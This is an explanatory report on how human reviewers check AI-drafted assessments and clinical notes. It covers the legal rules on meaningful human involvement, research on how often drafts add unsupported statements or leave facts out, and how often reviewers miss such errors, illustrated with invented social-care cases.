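Cases are easier for regulators when no human reviewed the decision. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The case covered events between 2018 and 2022, and Uber has appealed. "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human," the authority's deputy chair said, as quoted in Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). The fine is a strong warning against having no reviewer, but it offers little guidance on how much an existing reviewer has to do.

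A recent Austrian case is more useful on that point. Shoosmiths lists the controls that persuaded the court that a process was not solely automated. They included training advisers in independent assessment, routinely scrutinising results, keeping records and discussing outcomes with the people concerned. Discussing the outcome takes little time and could be very effective. For example, Mr Hall's daughter could point out that she phones every evening and does not visit.

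### Rules about the reviewer

The EU AI Act regulates the reviewer more directly for high-risk systems, through duties on both the supplier and the organisation using the system. Under Article 14, the supplier must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limitations, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. An organisation could struggle to show that it supports a reviewer whose caseload leaves two minutes per draft.

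These duties begin on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in Annex III, but they won't apply to a summarising tool that is exempt because its task is preparatory.

California's privacy regulator has written perhaps the clearest definition of human involvement. Its rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and businesses using such technology for significant decisions must comply from 1 January 2027. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. The rules apply to businesses, so they would not cover a public body like Mr Hall's council even in California. An earlier draft would also have covered tools whose output was a key factor in a human's decision, but the regulator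 dropped that part before adopting the rules.

US federal agencies follow M-25-21, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. AI is "high-impact" under the memorandum when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to introduce minimum practices for such systems, including testing before use, an impact assessment, operator training, human oversight and a way to appeal.

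| Rules | Who may review | When | Authority needed | What the reviewer considers | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR, Article 22A, as read in the ICO's draft | Someone trained and qualified to understand the system | Before the decision applies to the person, every time | Discretion to alter the decision | The data and factors behind the decision | How the human was involved |
| EU GDPR, Article 22, as read by regulators | Someone competent to change the decision | As part of taking the decision | Authority to change it | All the relevant data | Degree and stage of human involvement, in the impact assessment |
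| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (high-risk systems, from December 2027) | People with competence, training and support | While the system is in use | Power to disregard or override the output | The output and the system's known limits | System logs, for at least six months |
| California's rules (businesses, from January 2027) | Someone who knows how to interpret the output | When making the decision | Authority to make or change the decision | The output and any other relevant information | None in the definition |
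| US federal memorandum M-25-21 | Operators with suitable training | While the system is in use | Oversight and intervention suited to the use | Not specified | Impact assessment |

None of these rules sets a minimum time for a review or a maximum number of drafts per reviewer. This is understandable, since a good reviewer might need one minute for a simple renewal and an afternoon for a safeguarding case. But it also means an organisation can write a compliant policy and then give its staff too little time to follow it.

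### The incentive to add a signature

Huq points out that the UK's Article 22C safeguards do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even when AI materially influenced the result. If a council's software wrongly refuses someone support on its own, that person can demand information, human intervention and a chance to contest the decision. Article 22C gives them none of these rights if a manager wrongly refuses support after relying on a faulty AI draft.

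Critics can fairly object that such a rule gives organisations a reason to add a person but no reason to make that person useful. Shoosmiths describes how organisations could escape the prohibition under the old law by adding a human, and argues that the reform removes this incentive except where special category data is involved. That exception covers nearly all of social care and medicine. Elsewhere, some of the incentive probably remains, because handling representations and challenges costs more than getting a signature.

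An organisation whose reviewers rubber-stamp drafts is still subject to Articles 22B and 22C, and it is breaking them if it has provided no safeguards. The ICO's treatment of the "red" candidates supports this. But somebody has to discover the rubber-stamping before the law can be enforced. The person affected may not know that software was involved, and the ICO learned about the recruiters from employers who had agreed to talk.

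A better reply is that other legal duties apply regardless of how much the human contributed. Huq relies on the duty of inquiry from the *Tameside* case, which the House of Lords decided in the 1970s. A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, and the education secretary ordered it to go ahead with comprehensive schools instead, partly because teachers were threatening not to help select pupils. He had never established whether the council could select pupils without them. Lord Diplock's test was whether the education secretary had asked the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. Huq argues that an official who relies heavily on AI should likewise make reasonable inquiries into whether the system is suitable and reliable.

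*The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a barristers' opinion commissioned by the campaign group Open Rights Group, applies similar principles to the Home Office's AI summaries of asylum interviews. The barristers see no problem if the caseworker uses the summary as an aid and still properly considers all the source material. If the caseworker reads only the summary, and it omits something relevant, they see a significant risk that the decision is unlawful. In their view, it is not enough for the software to have taken a fact into account if the caseworker did not. They also think fairness entitles asylum seekers to know about the tool and to receive its summary, so that they can correct it. At the time of the opinion, applicants were apparently neither told about the tool nor given the summary.

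This is an opinion written for a campaigning client from public information, and no court has ruled on the point. It does address a problem that Article 22A does not cover, in which a human thinks hard about the wrong facts.

In public law, courts mainly let the authority decide how far to inquire. Huq notes that a judge will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries made, not merely because a further check would have been sensible. The legal scholar Paul Craig, whom Huq discusses, doubts whether that standard is searching enough for AI. Huq thinks it can be, because when officials rely heavily on a system, facts about its reliability may become essential to a rational decision. Private employers and insurers generally do not owe this public law duty to inquire.

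So the criticism holds for much of the private sector and is weaker for public bodies. Legislators could address it by basing duties on the output's influence on the decision, as the SCHUFA ruling and the US federal memorandum do in different ways. Canada's directive already applies to a summary that an officer reads while deciding, whoever makes the final decision. Under such a rule, an organisation gains much less by having a person sign off.

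### Two minutes with Mr Hall's assessment

Suppose Mr Hall's assessment is 1,500 words long. The log shows that the social worker opened the AI draft at 16:58 and signed it at 17:00. At an ordinary reading speed of about 250 words a minute, the social worker could have read about a third of it in two minutes.

A two-minute review is not unlawful in itself. A social worker could have done the essential thinking beforehand, by writing up separate notes and reaching a view of Mr Hall's needs, and then checked only the draft's conclusion. The council would need those notes to prove this, and the assessment on file would still contain the claim that Mr Hall manages the stairs independently.

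Suppose the tool proposed the outcome. The draft ended with "no eligible needs", the social worker signed it without forming a separate view, and the manager approved it along with a dozen others. The review was early enough, because both people acted before the council told Mr Hall anything. Both could influence the result, and the manager had authority to change it. But neither considered the facts behind the conclusion, so the decision was probably solely automated. It used health data, so Article 22B applies, and the council would have to show that the law authorised it to decide in this way and that a substantial public interest condition applied. If Article 26 of the EU AI Act applied, the council would be more clearly at fault for giving the job to someone without the time to do it.

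A phone call from the manager to the daughter could change the analysis. The manager would hear about the falls, weigh them against the draft and make a recognisably human decision. A short note of the call would be the record the ICO asks for.

A tool that only summarises is a harder case. The manager reads the summary, thinks about it for ten minutes and refuses the morning visit. Article 22A is probably satisfied because a person evaluated the case and made the decision, but the summary still omits Mr Hall's falls and he is no safer. A *Tameside* claim could also fail, since a court may find it reasonable for a manager to trust an assessment signed by a qualified colleague. The claim would be stronger if the council already knew that its tool tended to omit information and had done nothing about it.

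Mr Hall has one protection that the asylum seekers seem to lack. The Care Act requires the council to give a written record of his needs assessment to him and to anyone else he chooses. If he chooses his daughter, she will see the statement that she visits every day and can point out the error if it is wrong.

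## What reviewers should check, and against what

Mr Hall's daughter could spot the error about her visits because she knows how often she goes round. A reviewer usually has to compare the draft with something else. For most kinds of error, the reviewer can start with a sentence in the draft and look for what supports it. To find an omission, the reviewer has to start with the source record and look for each important fact in the draft, because there is no sentence to check.

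In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4, an OpenAI model, write 450 notes from transcripts of mock GP consultations. Two doctors looked for evidence in the transcript for every sentence of each note, then went through every sentence of the transcript to see whether the note had left out anything clinically relevant. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, so a major error is much the same as a consequential one.

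### Checking the draft against the record

To find unsupported additions, the reviewer checks each statement against the source record and deletes or queries any that the record doesn't support. Plans and next steps are the best place to start, because major additions were most common there in Asgari and colleagues' notes. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 repeatedly invented follow-up appointments with specialists. An invented referral is a serious error because readers may assume the referral has already been made and not make one themselves.

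Negative statements need particular care. Of the additions that Asgari and colleagues found, about 30% contradicted a relevant fact from the consultation. A reviewer who only checks that the conversation covered the topic will miss these. Other negatives concern things that never came up. Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate* describes the Ontario auditor general's findings on tests of 20 AI note-writing products, nine of which made things up. One note included "no masses found" when the recording didn't mention masses. A doctor reading that would think somebody had examined the patient.

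Names, dates and amounts are quick to check, but people misremember what their tablets are called and how much rent they pay, so a prescription or a tenancy agreement is better evidence than the recording. In the Ontario tests, 12 of the 20 products recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. The tests took place before Ontario recommended the products to its doctors in 2024, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), so some of the products have probably improved since.

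A draft can also attribute a true statement to the wrong person. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, interviewed 30 clinicians in California, some of whom had seen the tool record someone else's history as the patient's, in one case a spouse's organ transplant. The review article *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* explains that a clinician's question can also end up in the note as something the patient reported. The reviewer should check who said each personal fact, and about whom, against the audio or with someone who was in the room. The transcript's speaker labels aren't enough, because the software may have put them on the wrong lines.

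Abbreviations in a source record's written notes cause trouble. In *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists*, Ozkara Menekseoglu, Weibezahl and colleagues (2026) had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, rewrite German psychiatrists' notes in plain language for patients. One antidepressant prescription ended in "n3", which refers to the packet size, but the model rewrote it as "three times a day". The reviewer should check an abbreviation with the person who wrote it or against an agreed list. Guessing from the context is risky, since that is presumably how the model got it wrong.

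Drafts also present inferences as observations. One clinician told Guo and colleagues that after hearing "possibly", "the AI writes it as if it's definitive". Another found a draft that attributed the clinician's own diagnosis to the patient. The reviewer should check that the wording of each important statement makes clear how anyone knows it. For example, "Mr Hall is unsteady" is a conclusion, whereas "Mr Hall held the wall as he crossed the room" describes what the social worker saw, so a manager can judge what it means.

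A draft can also narrow a professional judgement. A psychiatrist had written "No suicidality", but the model wrote that the patient did not express any suicidal thoughts. The psychiatrist's wording also ruled out suicidal intentions and behaviour.

Slanted wording is harder to identify. In another of the psychiatric notes, the patient had forgotten an appointment and apologised. In the rewritten version, the patient expressed regret, and a supportive phone call became "compassionate". These changes did little harm, but a draft that changed "would rather not have a carer" to "refuses care" could lead to someone losing their support. The reviewer can catch such changes by comparing the draft's verbs and adjectives with those in the record.

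Some slant only shows up across many drafts, so the organisation has to compare drafts in bulk to find it. Social Work Today describes a study of care records from an English council in which some models consistently played down women's needs. Summaries about men were much more likely to include words like "disabled" and "complex".

To check a citation, the reviewer opens the document and finds the passage. Confirming that the document exists is not enough, because a model may cite a real policy for something that isn't in it.

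Reviewers should check the conclusion last. Without looking at it, the reviewer lists the facts that passed the other checks and decides what follows from them. Reading the conclusion first makes this much harder to do honestly. If the reviewer's answer differs from the draft's, either the draft or the reviewer's list is missing a fact, or there is a judgement the reviewer needs to explain.

### Why an omission doesn't show

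The tool could write "Mr Hall manages the stairs independently" after a visit where his daughter says he has fallen twice this month. It could also write exactly the same draft after a visit where he hasn't fallen and she doesn't mention falls. However carefully they read the draft, a reader couldn't tell which visit it came from.

Experience helps a little. A good social worker may wonder why an assessment of an 81-year-old just out of hospital doesn't mention falls, and a template with a heading for falls would make the gap more obvious. But both help only when a whole topic is missing. A draft that reported only one of the person's two falls would fill the heading and raise no suspicion.

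Working through the source record is more dependable but slow. In Asgari and colleagues' study, the average transcript had 110 sentences and the average note had 29. A reviewer who attended the visit can do a faster check by writing down the five or six most important facts before opening the draft, then confirming that the draft includes them all. This relies on memory, so it works best on the day of the visit.

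### When the source record is wrong

Software also produces the transcript, so a draft can match the transcript and still repeat its mistakes. Nolan and Burke (2026), in *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions*, tested Google's NotebookLM, then running the Gemini 2.5 Flash model, on 12 practice consultations between medical students and actors. It missed or got wrong only 3.3% of the words. But consultations averaged 2,226 words, and the average transcript contained 19 errors that changed the meaning of a word or phrase, including eight that involved medical terms.

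NotebookLM got 7.2% of the patients' words wrong, compared with 1.9% of the students', and an assessment usually depends on what the patient said. Other settings may do better, since only three actors played the patients and a better microphone reduced the errors. Even so, a reviewer should check any fact that could change the decision against the audio.

Interpreters can introduce errors before the software does anything. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two AI products on recordings of simulated consultations containing 20 interpreter errors. One product carried 11 of the errors into its notes and the other carried 12. Ten of the 20 errors were in interpreting the patient's words, and one product passed on eight of these while the other passed on all ten. In one example, the interpreter left out a patient's remark about not hearing well. The remark is still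 on the recording, but only a reviewer who speaks the patient's language could find it.

Where the recording itself is wrong, the reviewer can check older records or ask the person the draft describes.

### How often drafts contain these errors

Published error rates vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of AI medical summaries, gives a range of 1.47% to 61.6% for hallucinations alone.

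Two more studies help to fill in the picture. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, report on a pilot in which 31 doctors used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them. They do not name the model. Grolleau and colleagues (2026) had doctors judge 100 summaries by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their results appear in a survey of the evidence by Hudon (2026), in *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?*

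| Study | Model | What people checked | Unsupported additions | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | GPT-4 | 450 notes of mock GP consultations | 1.47% of note sentences | 3.45% of transcript sentences |
| Williams and colleagues | GPT-4 | 100 emergency department summaries | 42% of summaries | 47% of summaries |
| Taylor and colleagues | Not named | 356 notes of real clinic visits | 11.5% of notes | 18% of notes |
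| Grolleau and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 clinical summaries | 2% of summaries | 25% of summaries |
| Ozkara Menekseoglu and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20 rewritten psychiatric notes | Speculation in 95% of notes | None found |

Both studies in the first two rows used GPT-4, and their results are closer than they look. Asgari and colleagues found 191 unsupported sentences in 450 notes, so at most 42% of the notes contained one. The true share was probably lower, because some notes will have had several. Williams and colleagues' figure is also a little inflated, because in 15 cases the model filled in words that someone had blacked out to protect the patient's privacy, which wouldn't happen in normal use.

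The notes that Asgari and colleagues studied contained 286 major omissions and 84 major hallucinations. They conclude that hallucinations are more likely to cause harm, because 44% of hallucinations were major compared with 17% of omissions. This is true of a single error, but omissions were much more common. Williams and colleagues also rated the omissions in their summaries as slightly more harmful on average than the hallucinations. A reviewer who only looks for invented statements is therefore likely to miss most of the serious errors.

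The doctors in the pilot rated 5.3% of the notes as containing an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. If those notes were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 had one. The doctors judged notes of their own appointments, usually within a few hours, and did not compare them with a transcript. They would have missed anything that the software left out and they had forgotten, so the 18% figure for omissions may well be too low.

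The psychiatric notes show how much what reviewers should check depends on the task. Three psychiatrists counted 134 errors in 20 notes, and 55 of them were speculation. When a note mentioned that the patient's family doctor was going on holiday, the model added that this might affect the patient's care. The psychiatrists found no omissions, probably because the instructions stressed keeping all the content. They disagreed fairly often about what counted as an error, so the total is rough.

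The prompt can matter as much as the model. Asgari and colleagues, who all worked for Tortus AI, a company with its own note-writing product, cut the major omissions in a set of 25 notes from 24 to 10 by changing only the prompt. When they had the model list the facts before writing the note, major omissions rose to 47. A council therefore can't work out its tool's error rate from the name of the underlying model.

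People make these mistakes too. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, 22 doctors judged summaries of 100 hospital stays without knowing whether a doctor or GPT-4 Turbo had written them. Hudon reports that GPT-4 Turbo's summaries had slightly fewer hallucinations than doctor-written summaries (0.23 per summary compared with 0.31) but about twice as many omissions (1.75 compared with 0.86). Reviewers used to checking colleagues' work may therefore need to spend more time looking for what is missing.

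OpenAI and Google have released better models since most of these studies, so the rates are probably too high for a tool bought today. Omissions seem to be declining more slowly than inventions. In *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal*, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered questions about research papers without making anything up, but 67 of GPT-5's answers and 68 of Gemini's left out something the experts had included. Many of those omissions were minor, and reading a paper differs from summarising a home visit, but the pattern matches Grolleau and colleagues' results.

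### How much checking a document needs

No organisation could run all of these checks on every document. The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026) sets out a short version for low-risk internal uses that don't affect anyone's rights. The reviewer scans the output and verifies the "critical facts that would cause harm if wrong". The main things to check are names, dates, amounts and thresholds, then policy references and any conclusions. For repetitive jobs such as turning scanned pages into text, checking a sample may be enough. Higher-risk uses need more detailed requirements, which the document leaves to whoever proposes the use.

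This is a sensible minimum that a busy person could follow. But everything on the list is already in the draft, so the method is poor at finding omissions. For the imaginary council's meeting notes, it would also help to ask someone who was there whether anyone said something about a particular person that the draft leaves out.

Forensic psychiatry reports, which give a court an expert's opinion on matters such as a defendant's mental state, are at the other extreme. Hudon argues that it is reasonable to use AI to index documents and build timelines for these reports, but not to shape the opinion. The reviewer should check every material statement against the underlying documents and rewrite the reasoning. Hudon considers omission arguably the most dangerous error in these reports, because leaving out one sentence about intoxication or a contradictory witness can change the whole report's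 meaning. Hudon also acknowledges that little research directly examines AI in forensic reports, so these recommendations rely on evidence from ordinary medical notes.

Close review of an eligibility assessment should trace every material statement and reach the conclusion afresh in the same way, even though the assessment doesn't face cross-examination. This will take longer than the ten extra minutes per assessment that the imaginary council has allowed. At the speaking rate in Nolan and Burke's consultations, a forty-minute visit produces about 6,200 words, which take 25 minutes to read, so ten minutes would cover less than half of them. Links from each sentence to its source would speed up the search for unsupported additions, but not the search for omissions.

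### One draft reviewed twice

Mrs Lowe, who is also invented, is 79 and has asked her council for help at home. The source record for her assessment contains the following:

- On the recording, Mrs Lowe says she washes at the sink. She hasn't used the bath since she slipped getting out of it in September.
- Her son Peter says he has a bad back and can't lift her. He visits on Mondays and Thursdays.
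- Mrs Lowe says she pays a neighbour £15 a week to do her shopping.
- When the social worker asks about her tablets, Mrs Lowe says she missed them on two days last week.
- The social worker's notes read: "Long pause before answering about tablets."
- A letter from her GP, dated 20 October, reads: "New blood pressure tablets. R/V 6/52." This is medical shorthand for a review in six weeks.

The AI draft reads:

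> Mrs Lowe washes independently. She has a bad back. Her son Peter visits on Mondays and Thursdays, and she pays a neighbour £50 a week for shopping. She admitted being confused about her tablets, which her GP reviews six times a year. The social worker has referred her for a bath rail. Under section 12 of the council's bathing policy, washing at a sink meets the need to keep clean. Mrs Lowe has no eligible needs.

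Oregon's short check isn't meant for a document like this, but trying it on the same text shows what it can and can't find.

| Draft | Short check | Close review |
|---|---|---|
| Washes independently | Probably accepts it | Adds the slip in September and that she no longer uses the bath |
| Has a bad back | May accept it | Corrects this to Peter, and adds that he can't lift her |
| Peter's visits | Confirms the days | Confirms the days |
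| £50 a week | Corrects it to £15 | Corrects it to £15 |
| Admitted being confused about her tablets | Should check it, because mistakes with medicine can cause harm | Replaces it with the two missed days and the long pause |
| GP reviews tablets six times a year | Checks the figure, but may not know the shorthand | Changes it to a review due around 1 December |
| Referred for a bath rail | Looks for the referral, finds none and deletes the sentence | Deletes it and asks whether she needs a rail |
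| Section 12 of the policy | Opens the policy, finds only nine sections and deletes the sentence | Does the same |
| No eligible needs | Sees nothing in the corrected draft to contradict it | Sets it aside and starts again from the facts |

The short check works well for the shopping money, the referral and the policy. But the draft still doesn't mention the slip in the bath and still ends with "no eligible needs". With its most obvious mistakes gone, it may even look more trustworthy.

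In the close review, the reviewer knows that Mrs Lowe is avoiding the bath after a slip, that her son can't lift her and that she sometimes misses her new tablets. These facts are not enough to prove that she is eligible for support or to justify refusing it. Nobody asked whether she could use the bath with help, or why she missed the tablets. She may have forgotten them, or stopped taking them because they made her dizzy, which could also make another slip more likely. The reviewer needs to ring Mrs Lowe and ask before writing any conclusion.

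## What reviewers catch and what they miss

Mrs Lowe and the reviewer who found every error in her assessment are invented. Real reviewers catch some kinds of error far more often than others. An organisation most needs to know the catch rate, which is the share of consequential errors in AI drafts that review finds and corrects. Researchers rarely measure exactly that. They tend to count every error of a certain type, including harmless ones, and most have studied doctors.

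### A trial in a children's emergency department

In October 2026, researchers posted a randomised trial on the preprint site medRxiv. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports the main findings. The researchers assigned 153 children leaving a paediatric emergency department to two groups. For one group, staff assembled the discharge documents from standard templates. For the other, an AI model running on the hospital's own computers wrote a draft, and a clinician reviewed it before signing. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them with AI drafts.

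The trial mainly tested whether families understood what had happened and what to do next, and both groups did about equally well. The clinicians' edits are more relevant to planning a review arrangement. Clinicians changed 48 of the 58 drafts, removing 18 of the model's 22 unsupported additions but correcting only 6 of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly.

These are small numbers. If we treat each error as a separate test, the 95% confidence range runs from about 61% to 93% for additions and from 13% to 48% for abbreviations. The ranges don't overlap, so the gap is probably real.

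A doctor who has just treated a child will probably notice if the note mentions an X-ray that never happened. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is harder to notice because something like it does belong in the note. For example, doctors write "NAD" for both "no abnormality detected", which is the result of an examination, and "no acute distress", which describes how the child seemed. Either phrase looks fine in the record of a child who is well enough to go home, so to spot a swap, the reviewer would have to stop at an unremarkable phrase and wonder what the original letters meant.

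Reviewers left 20 of the 44 errors in place. The raters judged that none of the discrepancies in the physicians' final records was seriously consequential in either group. This is good news, but 58 AI-assisted records are too few to rule out rare serious errors. Even if one record in 20 contained a serious error, a sample of 58 would include none about 5% of the time. The trial also took place in a single department and did not follow the children's long-term health.

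A wrong abbreviation could matter more in documents like the psychiatric notes described earlier, where a model turned the packet size of an antidepressant into "three times a day". If reviewers miss most errors of this kind, some patients will eventually read the wrong dose.

### Patient messages with seeded errors

Biro and colleagues (2025) got a much worse result in a simulation, summarised in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area each saw 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that they could edit before "sending". The researchers had seeded errors in four of the replies to test whether the doctors would find them.

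The 20 doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Each of the four faulty drafts was missed by at least 13 doctors, and only one doctor dealt with all four. The faults included harmful omissions as well as wrong facts.

According to the medical reference service epocrates, between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts went out with no edits. Since the doctors missed about 67%, they must have edited roughly another quarter and sent them without properly fixing the error. Someone who only counted edits would have thought the doctors had reviewed those edited drafts carefully.

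After the exercise, 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use, although more than a fifth of the drafts had been faulty.

The doctors may have been less careful than usual, because no real patient was waiting for an answer. Doctors also use drafts differently in practice. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in live pilots doctors made little use of AI drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they did use. A doctor who ignores a bad draft can't pass on its mistakes, but editing a draft doesn't guarantee finding them, since a doctor can rewrite the greeting and leave the wrong advice in place.

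The two studies' results probably differ largely because of what the reviewers already knew. The emergency clinicians were checking accounts of children they had just seen, while the doctors in the simulation were answering people they had never met. Mr Hall's social worker is more like the emergency clinicians, and his team manager is more like the doctors in the simulation.

### The splint that nobody applied

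In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues (2025) report a test at a large hospital in Seoul. Six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes by hand for 50 past cases. After an hour's break, they edited AI drafts for the same cases in a different order.

An audit of the 50 drafts found one fabrication, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors deleted it, but the least experienced left it in.

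An example with one error and one junior doctor can't establish a catch rate or prove that experience helps. It is still a reasonable warning, because checking drafts looks like routine work and managers may be tempted to give it to junior staff.

The audit also found omissions in six drafts. The researchers checked the doctors' handwritten notes for the same cases and found that 21 of 36 left out the same item. They infer that the missing details were not very important. That may be right, although busy doctors sometimes leave out important things too. The study doesn't report how often the doctors restored the missing details when they edited the drafts, which is what Mr Hall's council would most want to know.

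### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the usual explanation, and some evidence supports it. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging*, a review of AI in diagnosing Alzheimer's disease, describes research in which physicians were more likely to accept a correct diagnostic suggestion than to reject a wrong one. The order of right and wrong suggestions made no difference to how they treated the next one, so seeing a bad suggestion early apparently didn't make them more cautious.

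People don't always defer to machines, though. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* found that caseworkers were unlikely to change their decisions to match a score. When they disagreed with a score, they pointed out that the algorithm relied too heavily on past data and had no information about the context.

The difference may be that a caseworker usually has an opinion about a family before seeing the score. A draft arrives before the reviewer has written anything, so it can shape the reviewer's account. In Seoul, five of the six doctors produced edited notes that were closer to the AI draft than to their handwritten notes on the same patient. On a scale from 0 to 1, the edited notes' overlap in wording averaged 0.83 with the drafts and 0.69 with the handwritten notes. The meaning was similar in all of them, so this did little harm, but it suggests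 that reviewers mostly keep what they are given.

Errors are harder to spot in fluent text. *For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and wider healthcare, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Those reviewers did far better than the doctors in the message simulation. When speech recognition gets a word wrong, it often produces nonsense, which is easy to notice. A language model usually writes a good sentence whether or not it is true. Sarah Preum, one of the researchers behind a study of 146,000 online conversations between doctors and patients, says in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) that AI can sound like a doctor but not think like one.

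Some organisations may be making errors harder to spot. In *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, a webinar from CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care, the head of social work in Dumfries and Galloway says that staff must edit every note. Line managers then check that records are personal to the child and don't look as if AI wrote them. This is a good aim because adults who grew up in care may later ask to read their files. But a record can pass this check and still be wrong, and removing the signs of AI makes it harder for the next reader to tell which passages to doubt.

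**Errors are also rare** when counted by sentence. In the notes that Asgari and colleagues studied, about one sentence in 68 was an unsupported addition. A reviewer could read two notes without finding one, and would reasonably start to expect the next note to be fine too.

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for a tool among other objects on a screen. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Reading an assessment is a different task, but in both tasks people may well stop looking sooner when they keep finding nothing.

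An experiment with recruiters supports the same conclusion. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua (2022) had 181 professional recruiters assess job applications, some with help from a good AI system and others from a poorer one. Recruiters with the better system judged the applications less accurately and spent less time and effort on them.

A better tool can therefore leave more errors in the file. Suppose a council's 100 monthly assessments contain ten consequential errors and staff catch 80% of them, leaving two. The supplier then releases an improved version that makes only five, but staff relax and catch half, leaving two and a half on average. These figures are invented, and a large enough improvement in the tool would outweigh any loss of attention. But the council couldn't tell from the supplier's accuracy figures whether more or fewer errors were getting past its staff.

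Attention also fades over a session. In a 1948 experiment, Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report when it made a double jump. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. A manager who approves a dozen assessments at the end of an afternoon is in a similar position, but the assessments also come with persuasive explanations of why everything is normal.

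**Time pressure** is easier to see in the published figures. The doctors in Seoul spent a median of 32 seconds on each note with an AI draft and 69.5 seconds without one. Clinicians in simulations cited by O'Kane and colleagues needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft. The notes were of different kinds, so neither figure is the right one, but a hospital that planned for 32 seconds when its staff needed 4.5 minutes would get very little checking.

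Careful editing may take longer than writing, a possibility Dartmouth reports for messages to patients. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a small randomised trial with eye doctors at Kyoto University Hospital, found that reviewing AI drafts saved about a minute per discharge summary, but the result was too uncertain to distinguish from no saving. Doctors who edited AI drafts took longer over referrals than those who wrote them from scratch.

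Several of the studies that O'Kane and colleagues reviewed found that clinicians spent less time on notes while the notes got longer. Much of the saved time will have been typing, but staff who have less time for longer notes are probably skimming some of the text.

### Social workers can only report what they caught

The Ada Lovelace Institute's 2026 study is the closest evidence from social care. Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, explained in the CELCIS webinar that most of its 39 interviews were with social workers in England and Scotland who had used the tools, and the rest were with senior managers and experts from industry and universities. Many of the social workers were very positive. Some said they had halved the time they spent on documents, and some were working normal hours for the first time in years. Others saved two or three minutes now and then.

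In these interviews, social workers described false reports of suicidal thoughts, which shows that they sometimes catch serious errors. The interviews can't show what share of errors they catch, because people can only describe errors they noticed. If a social worker has caught two false statements this year, the drafts may have contained two or ten.

The interviews also don't show whether more checking helps, because checking times varied widely but the researchers did not test whose documents were more accurate. Some social workers may have spent their extra hours finding omissions, or just rewording sentences that were already true. BASW's *Social workers risk legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports that the institute called for research into how much oversight is needed. Without that research, employers have little evidence on which to base a minimum checking time.

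BASW reports that some of the social workers worried the tools removed their professional judgement and their voice. A social worker who has to put into words what troubled them about a visit may realise something while writing it down. Someone correcting a finished paragraph has less reason to do that thinking, and comparing the draft with the recording wouldn't show what they might have realised.

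### Ben Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green thinks carelessness doesn't fully explain why human review fails. His paper *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee automated systems, and argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight required. They struggle to judge the quality of an algorithm's output, and they often override it when it is right and follow it when it is wrong.

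Green's second and more troubling contention is that the promise of human oversight in these policies gives governments a reason to adopt tools that would otherwise look too flawed to use. When something goes wrong, the frontline worker who was supposed to catch it takes the blame instead of the agency and the supplier. Green would require agencies to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works before they adopt a tool.

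Much of the research Green draws on concerns predictions, such as the risk that a defendant will reoffend. A prediction is much harder to check than whether a child had an X-ray, because the predicted event hasn't happened yet. The paediatric trial suggests that reviewers who know the case can remove most invented details, so it would be too strong to say that people can't review AI drafts at all.

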